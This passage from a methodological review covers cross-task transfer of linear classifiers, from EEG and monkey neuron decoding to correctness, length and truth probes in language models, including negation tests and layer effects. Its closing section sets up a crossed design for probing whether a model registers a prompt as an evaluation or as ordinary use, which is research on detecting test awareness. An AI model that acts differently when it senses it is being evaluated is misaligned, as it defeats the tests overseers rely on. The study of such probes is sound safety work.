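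The classifier could have used response speed as a shortcut. In the flanker task, errors were 69 milliseconds faster than correct responses on average, but in the rotation task the difference was only 10 milliseconds and not statistically significant. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to explain the transfer. The result was weaker for individuals than for the group. Transfer from flanker to rotation was significant in 10 of the 20 people, and transfer in the other direction in 13. Plewan and colleagues caution that each person did both tasks in succession, when the EEG signal is fairly stable, so a classifier might do worse on another day.

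### A boundary that became general with learning

Recordings of single neurons show the clearest separation between decoding and transfer. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques a colour followed by a shape. A square meant a reward was coming if it followed blue, and a diamond meant the same if it followed green, so the colour set the context for interpreting the shape. Once the monkeys had learned this, the researchers added pink and khaki, which played the same two roles as blue and green.

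They recorded 356 neurons during this second phase and divided the sessions into four stages of learning. At each stage they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the contexts using one pair of colours and tested it on the other pair. Ordinary decoding of context did not change significantly between the first and last stages (p = 0.60), but transfer between the colour pairs improved (p = 0.02). By the end, transferred classifiers did about as well as ordinary ones. Context could be decoded throughout, but the neurons came to encode it more similarly for the two pairs.

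Individual neurons showed the same change. At first, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not correlate significantly with its preference between pink and khaki (r = −0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37.

In the first phase of the experiment, the distinction between rewarded and unrewarded combinations also came to generalise, but expecting a reward or preparing to move could have produced that result. Wójcik and colleagues avoided this confound in the context test by using only activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

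The comparison between stages is limited because the researchers moved the electrodes before every session to record new neurons, so they did not follow the same cells through learning. To check whether the different samples of neurons could explain the improvement, they randomly reassigned neurons between the first and last stages many times. This rarely produced a difference as large as the real one.

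### Mental workload

Transfer works much less reliably for mental workload, which is how much of a person's mental capacity a task uses. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 studies that used EEG to classify mental workload. Ten of them trained classifiers on one task and tested them on another. Accuracy usually fell sharply, and the successes involved similar tasks. Many used the n-back task, in which people decide whether an item matches the one shown n steps earlier.

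| Tasks | Accuracy across tasks | Relation between the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of n-back | 81% | Same format, different items to remember |
| n-back and addition | 89% | Both relied on memory, with similar difficulty ratings |
| n-back and arithmetic | 87% and 94% in two studies | Very easy and much harder levels in both |
| Three memory tasks | Below chance | Similar, but with different demands |

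In the last row, classifiers reached 86–89% within each task. In another study, a classifier was trained on a version of n-back and then applied to a flight simulator, where its predictions did not correlate with the difficulty of the flight.

These results suggest that many workload classifiers read the particular demands of their training task. Even classifiers that transfer successfully may do this, because one that reads memory load will transfer between two memory tasks without measuring workload in general. Pušica and colleagues describe a related shortcut within single experiments. Some studies made a task harder by adding subtasks, such as responding to radio messages, so a classifier could recognise the hardest level by detecting that the person was listening to speech.

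Part of the apparent drop may also come from inflated within-task scores. In 37% of the reviewed studies, researchers randomly divided short EEG segments between training and test sets. Two segments recorded moments apart could therefore end up in different sets, which makes the within-task score too high.

### Networks trained on many tasks

The workload results raise the question of when a system should develop a general variable. Johnston and Fusi studied this in artificial networks, where they could choose the variables and the tasks. Each input depended on five variables, which a separate network had scrambled into a code with few units active at once. Classifiers trained on half of the variables' range did much worse on the other half, although the scrambled code still held all the information.

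They then trained new networks on this code, varying the number of tasks from one to many. Each task divided the inputs into two classes with a randomly placed flat boundary through the space of the five variables. After training, they froze the network, chose a new task of the same kind, trained a linear classifier on half of the space and tested it on the other half. With only one or two training tasks, the network discarded most of the information irrelevant to those tasks, and the classifiers did poorly. With eight, accuracy on the other half exceeded 90%.

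A simplified version of the network helps explain why. For an input with underlying variables x, its training loss is

L = ½ ‖sign(Ax) − W r(x)‖²

Each row of A defines one task, so sign(Ax) lists the correct answers as +1 or −1. The vector r(x) is the activity in the network's last hidden layer, and W maps it to the network's answers. With P tasks and D underlying variables, the correct answers vary along only about min(P, D) main directions, because they all depend on the same few variables. Training strengthens those directions in r(x), so once there are enough tasks, an approximately linear copy of the variables dominates the layer.

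The tasks have to share this structure. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a class at random, one task's answers were little help in predicting another's, and the networks did not develop strongly general variables. But networks trained on 15 tasks with flat boundaries still passed the test when they also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks.

Wójcik and colleagues found that penalizing activity can also change which variables a network's units respond to. They trained small networks on a single task in which one of three input variables determined the answer. With a strong penalty on total activity, the units came to respond only to that variable, whereas without the penalty they kept responding to random mixtures of all three.

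### From brains to artificial networks

The test used on brain recordings can be applied directly to language models. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) measures cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) using eight task conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each division, a linear classifier is trained on three conditions from each group and tested on the remaining two. Shared confounds are a problem in both brain recordings and language models.

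A held-out score can mean something different for brain recordings than for neural networks, because brain recordings are noisy. The brain responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same picture, so a classifier can be tested on new recordings of the pictures it was trained on. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) argues that showing that a classifier separates cats from dogs requires testing it on animals that were not in the training set. In a network with fixed weights and no added randomness, the same input always gives the same activation, so even an ordinary held-out set has to contain new inputs.

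Brain data is also scarce. One of Plewan and colleagues' participants made only 12 errors in the flanker task, which left 24 trials for training and testing. With so little data, researchers often test only whether transfer is better than chance. A language model can process thousands of new statements. With that many examples, even a weak shared cue can make above-chance accuracy statistically significant, so the size of the transfer gap is more informative than a significance test.

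A study that records a few hundred neurons may miss the ones that carry a general variable. Voxel recordings can have the opposite problem, because each voxel combines the activity of many thousands of neurons. If neurons that respond to the sight of an apple lie next to others that respond to its touch, the same voxel will react to both, and a classifier may transfer even though no single neuron responds in both conditions. In an artificial network, researchers can record every entry of a layer's activation separately, so neither problem arises within that layer.

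## Transfer between existing datasets

Most transfer studies of language models use existing datasets. A researcher trains a probe on each one and tests every probe on all of them. The label is often whether the model answered a question correctly, since public question sets come with reference answers.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that information about whether an answer is right is concentrated in particular tokens, and that using those tokens made errors easier to detect. But their error detectors failed to generalise from one dataset to another. They concluded that, contrary to earlier claims, models do not encode truthfulness in one universal way. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

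*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) disputes this inference. A general direction may exist even if training on one dataset fails to find it, as in the two-coordinate example. The paper adds that good transfer doesn't rule out other directions that work in only one domain.

### Reading a transfer matrix

In a transfer matrix, each row is a probe and each column is a test set. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives a small example using probes that predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. The two datasets are TriviaQA and MNLI (in which the model decides how two sentences are logically related). The scores are AUROC.

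| Trained on | Tested on MNLI | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.868 | 0.934 |
| TriviaQA | 0.587 | 0.986 |

Each diagonal cell (0.868 for MNLI and 0.986 for TriviaQA) is both the source score for its row and the target-trained score for its column. The transfer gap is therefore the difference between the two cells in a column, which is 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.28 on MNLI. The MNLI probe scores higher on TriviaQA than on MNLI, but lower than the probe trained on TriviaQA.

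According to the paper, the asymmetry arose because the MNLI probe learned a general signal, while the TriviaQA probe learned one too specific to trivia. A shortcut in TriviaQA that MNLI lacks would produce this pattern. The asymmetry remained when the researchers looked only at wrong answers, with scores of 0.897 and 0.573, so the MNLI probe detected more than whether an answer was right.

An off-diagonal score should also be compared with a floor, the score a method could reach without reading the activations. For AUROC, the floor is 0.5. For accuracy, it is the share of the most common label, which varies between targets. If a model answers 94% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer as correct is 94% accurate.

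*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore subtracts this floor from each accuracy in a three-by-three matrix. Probes on a Llama model beat the floor by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on the others. Probes on a Gemma model had the largest margin on their own datasets but fell below the floor on average when transferred, though a shift in scores alone could explain that.

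Small test sets often produce AUROCs below 0.5 by chance. If a probe has no information and the test set contains m wrong answers and n right ones, then

standard error of AUROC = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

A score of 0.36 is good evidence of a reversal when there are 65 wrong and 65 right answers, because the standard error is 0.05. With 8 wrong and 122 right, the standard error rises to 0.11, and the same score could easily be due to chance.

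### Predicting errors before the answer

In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The probes read one layer at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the model's answer will be wrong.

The researchers used about 650 questions from each of 14 datasets. Five datasets were extractive, meaning that the prompt includes a passage and the model answers with a few words from it. The other nine contained open-ended medical questions without a passage. The table shows the average AUROC on each group.

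| Training data | Extractive targets | Medical targets |
|---|---|---|
| The target dataset itself | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| One other dataset from the group | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| All other datasets from the group | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| The same, with the best selection of 250 activation entries | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| All datasets from the other group | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Within the extractive group, probes trained on several datasets did as well on a new dataset as a probe trained on that dataset. Using only 250 of the 2,560 entries in each activation improved performance further, but 250 random entries already gave 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting fewer weights.

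Wording explains little of the extractive result. A classifier based on the words in the prompt scored 0.54, and one based on the prompt's length scored 0.52. On the medical questions, the word classifier scored 0.58 and the full probe scored 0.63, a difference within sampling error.

Transfer between the groups failed in both directions. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.44–0.56 on the extractive targets and 0.44–0.54 on the medical ones, so any average transfer was weak. But scores varied widely between datasets. The medical probe scored 0.36 on SearchQA, an extractive dataset. The model got 72 of the 130 test questions wrong, so this score is 2.8 standard errors below chance, which suggests a real reversal. The extractive probe also scored 0.36 on one medical dataset, MedRedQA, but that test set contained only eight wrong answers.

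Jafar and colleagues then tried to repair the failure by aligning the two groups' activations with a method called CORAL. It needs examples from the target but no labels. Let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the source and target activations, which record how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. CORAL multiplies each source activation by

A = C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2)

The first factor removes the correlations in the source activations and gives every direction equal variance. The second gives them the target's variances and correlations. The probe therefore trains on source activations with the same covariance as the target activations.

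Alignment did not help transfer between the groups. The average score was 0.46 on the extractive targets and 0.48 on the medical ones. Within the groups, alignment raised the medical average from 0.66 to 0.69 and lowered the extractive average from 0.81 to 0.79, starting from one selection of 250 entries.

CORAL can correct a difference in spread, but it uses no information about which direction separates right answers from wrong ones. Its failure is only weak evidence that spread was not the main problem, because each target supplied about a hundred unlabelled questions, too few to estimate the covariance of 2,560 entries well.

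### What similar tasks share

*Knowing When to Quit* uses probes that read a model's activations while it reasons. The probes transferred well from GSM8K to OlympiadBench, even though OlympiadBench is much harder. Phi-3-mini, one of the models, solves 87% of GSM8K problems but only 16% of OlympiadBench problems.

The study measures selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the attempts that remain after the model abandons the least promising ones. With 90% of attempts abandoned, a probe trained on OlympiadBench raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on that benchmark from 16% to 64%, while the best competing method reached 34%. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K left a slightly larger gap than the reverse, but the transferred probes beat all the competing methods in both directions, so a large change in difficulty does not always prevent transfer.

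Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found transfer to GSM8K much harder in *No Answer Needed*. Like Jafar and colleagues, they read the activations before the model starts its answer. They trained probes on TriviaQA and compared them with a classifier given only a separate model's embedding of the question. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test data | Probe | Text classifier |
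|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held out | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The text classifier did better on TriviaQA, but the probe did better on every new dataset except GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. But the probe did best on simple arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the subject matter cannot fully explain the GSM8K result. GSM8K problems take several steps, and it may be hard to predict from the question alone whether the model will make a mistake along the way. The probes in *Knowing When to Quit* could read the solution as it developed.

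Probes may transfer between the factual datasets because they read how familiar the model is with the subject of the question, which could be a general internal variable but is different from correctness. Among the right answers to the birth-year questions, the probe on a Mistral model gave the highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Across several models, scores were especially low for questions that the model answered with "I don't know". Familiarity would help predict success on questions about trivia, cities and people, but would be of little use for predicting success on a multi-step word problem.

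A probe might also read how hard a question is for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training classifiers to predict one model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models. If another model's activations work equally well, the classifier needs only information about the question that other models also represent.

Bhandari and colleagues used balanced labels based on an appended "True" or "False", so a probe cannot succeed through such cues alone. Probes trained on TriviaQA with these labels still reached AUROCs of 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA across three models. This is stronger evidence for a shared variable than transfer with ordinary labels.

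However, the balancing does not stop a non-linear probe from combining the appended word with another cue, such as the answer's length. If long answers are usually wrong, the probe can learn that "True" after a long answer is probably the wrong word and "False" the right one. Bhandari and colleagues' main probes were non-linear, so they could have used a cue of this kind.

PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects, so the models often replied with requests for clarification instead of answers, and the automatic grading counted these replies as wrong. On Qwen2.5-3B, a simple probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.54 on TriviaQA validation data but 0.67 on PopQA. The probe may have scored higher on PopQA because it detected requests for clarification, which were much less common in TriviaQA.

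In larger transfer matrices, probes also transfer better between similar datasets. According to Jafar and colleagues' summary, Duan (2026) tested correctness probes on seven datasets in three model families and found stronger transfer within task families than between them. But datasets in one family usually share their format, subject and sources of error, so the stronger transfer could come from either a shared variable or these shared data properties.

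### Choosing a source task

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, show how much the choice of source dataset can matter. They trained linear probes to predict, at each token of an answer, how many more tokens the model would write. Of their seven datasets, five contain ordinary questions and problems, and two are synthetic. In Count, the model counts from 0 up to a given number, and in Countdown it counts from the given number down to 0.

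The floor is the error from always guessing the target's median remaining length. It is a demanding comparison because it uses the target's own lengths, which a zero-shot probe does not. The table shows each probe's average error on Llama-3.1-8B divided by the floor, so a value below 1 means the probe has a lower error than the floor.

| Trained on | Count | Countdown | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
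|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Countdown | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| GSM8K | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| OpenThoughts | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Across three models, probes trained on natural text beat the target's floor in 29 of 44 transfers to a different dataset. Probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28, both from Count to Countdown, and never on natural text.

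The Countdown probe has the lowest error on its own task but does not beat the floor on any other task, probably because the number the model has just written in Countdown nearly determines how much remains. In Count, the numbers rise as the remaining length falls, so a probe following the current number would move its estimate the wrong way. Merzouk and colleagues give a similar explanation for both synthetic tasks, saying that one feature of the prompt fixes the length and a probe can use any direction that correlates with it.

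A probe's high score on the task it was trained on is therefore a poor reason to choose that task as a source. A better source has varied examples in which no single cue predicts the label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on TriviaQA, their most varied dataset, transferred best overall.

The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the difference. Each synthetic dataset had 301 training prompts, while GSM8K had 7,473. But OpenThoughts, a set of long reasoning problems, had only 800, and its probes beat the floor in 10 of 14 cells, compared with 9 of 14 for GSM8K.

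Training a probe on natural text does not guarantee transfer either. On Llama, the GSM8K probe beat only one of four floors. GSM8K was also the hardest dataset to transfer to, perhaps because its answers are short and a probe trained on longer ones predicts too many tokens. An error measured in tokens includes this offset even when the probe correctly tracks how the remaining length changes.

A probe can also beat the floor and still miss most of the readable information. On Countdown, the OpenThoughts probe was off by 101 tokens, compared with 118 for the floor and 4 for a probe trained on Countdown.

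These results suggest another explanation for the transfer between GSM8K and OlympiadBench. *Knowing When to Quit* notes that wrong reasoning tends to be longer than correct reasoning. If activations also indicate how much the model has left to write, a probe could partly predict failure from expected length on both datasets. Testing the probes on right and wrong solutions of equal length would show how much they depend on length.

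### Why a failed transfer has no identified cause

In the Gemma-3 study, the extractive and medical datasets differ in at least four ways. The extractive prompts contain a passage, their answers are much shorter, the topics are different, and so is the grading. An extractive answer counts as wrong if it overlaps too little with the reference answer, whereas another language model judges the medical answers. Jafar and colleagues attribute the failed transfer to the changes in context, topic and grading together.

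Separating four differences completely would take 16 groups of datasets, one for every combination, and the study has two. Adding more medical datasets would make the average more precise but wouldn't show which difference matters. The researchers did try four definitions of an error within the extractive group. Their best probes scored between 0.75 and 0.81 across them, so moderate changes in strictness had a limited effect there. This doesn't show what happens when the grading method changes along with everything else.

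Changing one property of the data at a time makes it clearer why probe scores drop between datasets. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026; also summarised by Jafar and colleagues) rewrote medical facts in different styles and separately compared medical specialties. Both changes lowered probe scores less than moving to another dataset did. Style and specialty are therefore unlikely to account for most of the drop between medical datasets, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the remaining differences.

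## Truth probes tested on negated and rephrased statements

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves the topic and the names unchanged. If a truth probe fails on the new sentence, the negation is an obvious candidate for the cause, whereas a probe that fails to transfer between two existing datasets could be failing for many reasons.

Suppose a probe has learned from affirmative sentences about cities and now meets their negations.

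| Sentence | True? | Do the names usually go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

A probe that reads only whether the city and country go together gives "Paris is not in France" the same high score as "Paris is in France". Negation swaps the true and false sentences but leaves this probe's scores unchanged, so an AUROC of 0.98 on the affirmative sentences becomes 0.02 on the negated ones. A probe that reads text probability would make similar errors. Marks and Tegmark note that after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

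Other cues produce different scores. The next table gives the AUROC for probes that read one property perfectly.

| Property the probe reads | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the names go together | 1 | 0 |
| Being true and containing no "not" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Presence of "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score near 0 on negated sentences is more informative than a score near 0.5, because it shows that the activations still separate true from false and that the probe reads this difference with the wrong sign. A score near 0.5 could mean that the information is missing or that the network uses a separate variable for negated sentences. Researchers have to score negated sentences separately to see a reversal, because a probe that reads association scores 0.5 overall on an equal mixture of affirmative and negated sentences.

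### The first negation test

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) created one of the first datasets for truth probes, with 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, companies and inventions. They trained small neural networks on activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B for five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did fairly well on the new topics. But few of the statements contained a negation, so a probe that picked up on associations between words rather than truth could have transferred just as well.

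Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and added a dataset about capital cities. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies. The table shows the range of accuracy across three of the model's last nine layers.

| Topic | Affirmative | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
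|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A shift in scores can't explain an accuracy of 37%. About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that labeled them all true or all false would still get about 50%. A probe can do much worse than that only if it accepts false statements more often than true ones.

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the unnegated form of every test statement, and on negations from the other topic. The reversal disappeared, but accuracy remained poor. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. The result for the new probes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes tested on science were trained on only 550 negated statements and more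 than 16,000 affirmative ones, so they could fit the training data well without accounting for negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that trains a probe without truth labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. A probe can make both terms zero by giving every affirmative statement a probability of 1 and every negated one a probability of 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations of the two groups separately. In LLaMA-30B this was not enough. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97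 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy was 55%. Here a syntactic confound, a feature of the grammar, had taken the place of truth.

Adding negations to the test data exposes only some confounds. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth in these datasets, such as being both true and commonly believed, or both true and easy to verify online. These properties are hard to separate from truth because researchers need statements they can label with confidence.

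### Training on statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the city statements together with an equal number of negations. Association agrees with truth in one half of this data and disagrees in the other, so it no longer predicts the label. Adding the negations raised average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the improvement came from negated statements about Spanish words, so it may be specific to sentences containing "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, although both kinds of statement differ greatly in structure from the other datasets.

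They also trained probes to tell probable from improbable text, using passages that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where false statements tend to be more probable than true ones. The truth probes therefore can't have been reading text probability alone.

Directions that classified statements better did not always influence the model more. The influence score, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly a direction makes the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 treat false Spanish statements as true. Adding the negated city statements to the training data raised the logistic regression direction's score from 0.13 to 0.33. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.28 to 0.07. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

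### A general direction and a polarity direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negation with two directions. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. An activation is then approximately

h = μ + y·t_G + y·p·t_P

where μ is an average that does not depend on truth. The general direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for both polarities. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement contains "not".

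Researchers can estimate both from the average activations of true and false statements of each polarity:

t_A = average of affirmative true − average of affirmative false = 2(t_G + t_P)

t_N = average of negated true − average of negated false = 2(t_G − t_P)

Adding t_A and t_N gives a multiple of t_G, and subtracting them gives a multiple of t_P. A probe that uses t_A separates the negated classes by

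t_A·t_N = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe performs at chance if the two directions are equally long and ranks false statements above true ones if t_P is longer. The same was true of the colour signal that flipped with the shape of the berry.

The name "polarity direction" can mislead, because a direction that recorded only the presence of "not" could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The product y·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", matching the first table's column for whether the names go together. So t_P may represent whether the names are associated, or it may represent a judgement about the sentence before the network has applied the "not". The city data can't distinguish these possibilities, because its associated names nearly always form a true affirmative sentence. Sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could distinguish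 them, because the names go together but the claim is false.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Each fact appeared in all four forms, and none of the test facts appeared in training.

| Direction | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | Affirmative | 0.981 |
| t_A | Negated | 0.079 |
| t_G | Negated | 0.954 |

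Estimating t_G requires labelled negations of other facts, so its score is not a zero-shot result. The score does show that missing information doesn't cause the reversal. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If those two vectors are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, which is consistent with the reversed score.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in Llama and Gemma models. Their classifier, which uses both directions, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. However, t_G may not be a single variable. A reader suggested that it might combine several features, some of which would flip under an untested change, such as a switch to French. Bürger replied that the team could not rule this out, although t_G had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different closing punctuation. A direction is therefore known to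 generalize only across the changes researchers have tried, and truth in other domains, such as ethics and fiction, needs separate tests.

### How the result depends on the layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities. The probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they generalised well in the middle layers.

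The relative strength of the two directions changed over the same layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the directions, the cosine between t_A and t_N is about −0.58 at layer 7 and zero at layer 12. The two-direction account then predicts a reversal at layer 7, chance performance around layer 12 and successful transfer later.

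Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in plots of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. The direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations at layer 6, roughly perpendicular to it at layer 11 and aligned with it at layer 15. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, and that a more abstract concept becomes prominent in later layers. Context may have a similar effect. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that truth directions with and without added context are roughly perpendicular in early layers and converge in the middle ones.

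Researchers who report a single layer could therefore conclude from layer 7 that the truth probe fails on negation, or from a later layer that it generalises. They could not detect this problem from the source score, which is nearly perfect at both layers. Choosing the layer on source data avoids using target labels, but here more than 20 layers look equally good on that data. Reporting the transfer score at every layer removes the need to choose.

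Poulis and colleagues point out that Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong. They regard the two-dimensional pattern as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Their measurements support this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the stage doesn't end at the same depth in every study. Vicidomini's reversed score came from layer 14 of 28. Levinstein and Herrmann got 37% accuracy even at layer 52 of 60, though they used an older model and more flexible probes, and took activations from the last word instead of the full stop.

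### Weaker and stronger models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that failures on negation come more from the language model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on the corresponding negations. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes generalised.

| Model | Topics out of 6 |
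|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The four kinds of probe differed little in all but the weakest models. This supports the argument, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A score of 0.51 therefore counts as a success, and scores of 0.49 and 0.02 both count as failures, although only 0.02 is clear evidence of a reversal.

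They also used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For the two 8B models, this gave layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Success on four topics and failure on two is unsurprising when neither direction dominates, and the same probes might have passed on all six a few layers later. For Llama-2-7B, the measure had a clear peak only for the Spanish words, so the chosen layer may have been a poor choice for the other topics. The trend across models could therefore reflect the layer at which each model completes the change, as well as whether it completes it at all.

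Bao and colleagues then trained probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored above 0.5 on every topic. On three topics, they did notably better with "and" than with "or".

Joining statements is an easier test than negating them, because association still predicts the label. A statement joined by "and" is true only if both halves are, so counting the associated pairs ranks every true statement above every false one. The same count works for "or". In Marks and Tegmark's city data, each half of an "and" statement is true with probability 1/√2, so that half of the combined statements are true. On these statements, a probe that classified the second half perfectly and ignored the first would still reach an AUROC of 0.79.

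The probes also transferred from statements to question-and-answer pairs. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, so the transfer gap was negative. This may be due as much to weak MMLU probes as to good transfer, since the MMLU probes had only about 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 entries. On TriviaQA, keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and discarded about a fifth of the answers. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones.

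### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Some statements gave the number of cities in a list that lie in a certain country, and others were equations with one, two or three operations. At layer 25, probes trained on single city statements transferred well to negations and to statements joined by "and", but poorly to counts from a list of five cities.

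Training on a simpler counting task did not help. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information that the transferred probe missed. With two cities, the model can check each one without keeping a count, and even probes trained and tested on lists of the same length scored lower once the lists had three cities.

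A probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the three simple kinds of city statement but did much worse on two-operation equations, so similarity of topic is a poor guide to transfer here. The final token of a longer equation may carry little that any linear probe can read, since even probes trained on three-operation equations did poorly on them. Poulis and colleagues also caution that the harder statements are longer.

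The final test placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple city statements, the truth directions found this way were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Transfer from arithmetic to these statements improved. Probes trained on two operations, which had transferred weakly without the question, averaged 0.96 with it. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence of the same length did not have this effect. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from the counting tasks.

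The question may lead the model to compute a yes-or-no answer by the final token, which would let probes read the same variable in every task. That variable could be the model's estimate of whether the statement is true or just the word it is about to output. These match whenever "yes" means "true", so separating them requires prompts in which the correct answer for a true statement is "no".

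## Tests that separate the label from the prompt's format and vocabulary

When the suspected confound is a property of whole datasets, such as the layout of their prompts, researchers can't separate it from the label with an edit as small as inserting "not". They can instead use a crossed design, in which they list the possible combinations of label and confound, find the ones missing from the training data, and create examples of them.

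Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or an ordinary user. Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks, many of them multiple-choice, while ordinary prompts come from chat logs. Let c be +1 for evaluation and −1 for ordinary use, and let f be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for conversational format. If the probe's score is αc + βf, the four combinations of c and f score as follows.

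| Context | Format | In the usual training data? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | Yes | α + β |
| Ordinary use | Conversational | Yes | −(α + β) |
| Evaluation | Conversational | No | α − β |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | No | β − α |

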